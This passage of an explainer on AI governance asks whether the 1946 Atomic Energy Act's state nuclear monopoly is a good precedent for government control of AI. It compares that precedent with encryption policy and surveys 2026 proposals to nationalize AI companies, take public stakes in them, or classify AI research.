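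### Has the comparison been tested yet?

When Congress created the monopoly in 1946, the government had already built atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan. In the act, Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident" and wrote that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". AI in 2026 was in nearly the reverse position, since hundreds of millions of people used it and nobody had seen it cause a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. The lack of a state monopoly on AI by the end of 2026 may therefore show only that the event that would prompt one has not happened.

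A defender of this view could add that AI in 2026 resembled nuclear physics in 1940. Mark and Scher recount that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers before any law required it because they feared a German bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor to slow neutrons, which helps sustain a chain reaction. German scientists got their measurement of graphite wrong, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise withheld their attacks on encryption from publication without any publicly known legal order. If so, voluntary secrecy could be an early stage of state control, whereas voluntary secrecy under the NSA's reviews of cryptography papers led to nothing stricter.

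The timing objection is reasonable, but it makes the nuclear comparison much less informative for now. Suppose that someone reasoning from nuclear history gives a 5% chance of a state takeover by the end of 2026 without a catastrophe, and a 60% chance after one. Someone reasoning from encryption gives 1% and 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show what each outcome would tell us:

- No catastrophe and no takeover: 0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96
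- A catastrophe, then a takeover: 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12
- A catastrophe, but no takeover: 0.40 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.42

A ratio above 1 favours the nuclear comparison. The first outcome barely favours either precedent, so someone who believes in either one could look at the years up to 2026 and keep the same opinion. The original table of predictions did not include this condition, and under that table the nuclear comparison still loses the point for ownership.

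The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards harder control: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Smaller versions of some of these have arguably already happened. The Cairo Review treats Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public as an early version of the first. The NSA was also using Mythos by spring, and by September a Chinese model could reportedly match Mythos's preview version at building cyberattack tools. The government responded with a voluntary review, an export letter and requests, and left the companies in private hands.

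A catastrophe would not recreate the conditions of 1946 either. Congress then made permanent in law a government monopoly that the wartime bomb project had already built. To create a similar monopoly on AI, it would have to take the technology away from some of the most valuable companies in the world. Röhrlich also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and many of the people involved doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading.

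### Proposals for state control

Several writers have proposed running AI as a government project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a project could do national security more harm than good if officials designed it carelessly. It adds that the government might not need to buy any companies if it controlled so much of the necessary computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues instead for a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership, since other countries might see a purely national project as a threat. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, suggests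 using the Energy Department's arrangement, in which private contractors run 17 national laboratories under a department that has long guarded nuclear secrets.

The proposals that got the most attention in 2026 were about money. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and appoint company directors. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading developers and make Americans partners in "this revolution". Lichtenberg reports that Sam Altman had already pitched a government stake to officials. In March, Altman had mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

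*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes turning both companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them, to keep useful technology going under democratic control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) is closer to the reasoning of 1946, because it calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn is also closer to that reasoning. It mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, though the Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

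David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government already under way, and could end in Chinese-style social control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a partial government stake would lead officials to choose which companies and technical ideas succeed. It recommends broad taxes and general regulation instead.

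Government shares in AI companies would be weak evidence for the nuclear precedent. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of bomb material so that nobody else could use it, whereas a fund that collects dividends from AI companies would benefit if they sold more. Government ownership would support the nuclear comparison only if officials took control of the models themselves or of the means to train them.

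### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher argue that the Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, including research at universities and companies. They think the president would need a new statute to classify this research, as he would for a compulsory licence. The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for securing supplies, so it would be a poor basis for suppressing papers.

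Even with a new statute, a ban on publishing research would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Enforcement would also be difficult, because people may be able to use a better training method on widely available hardware, whereas building a bomb requires material that is almost impossible to buy.

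*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which an international body would class restricted AI research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to basing AI policy on nuclear controls at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

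The United States had adopted neither scheme by the end of 2026. The nearest official step was the NSA's proposal to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work. It would cover a small part of AI research, within cryptography, a field the agency once tried and failed to bring under a law like the Atomic Energy Act.
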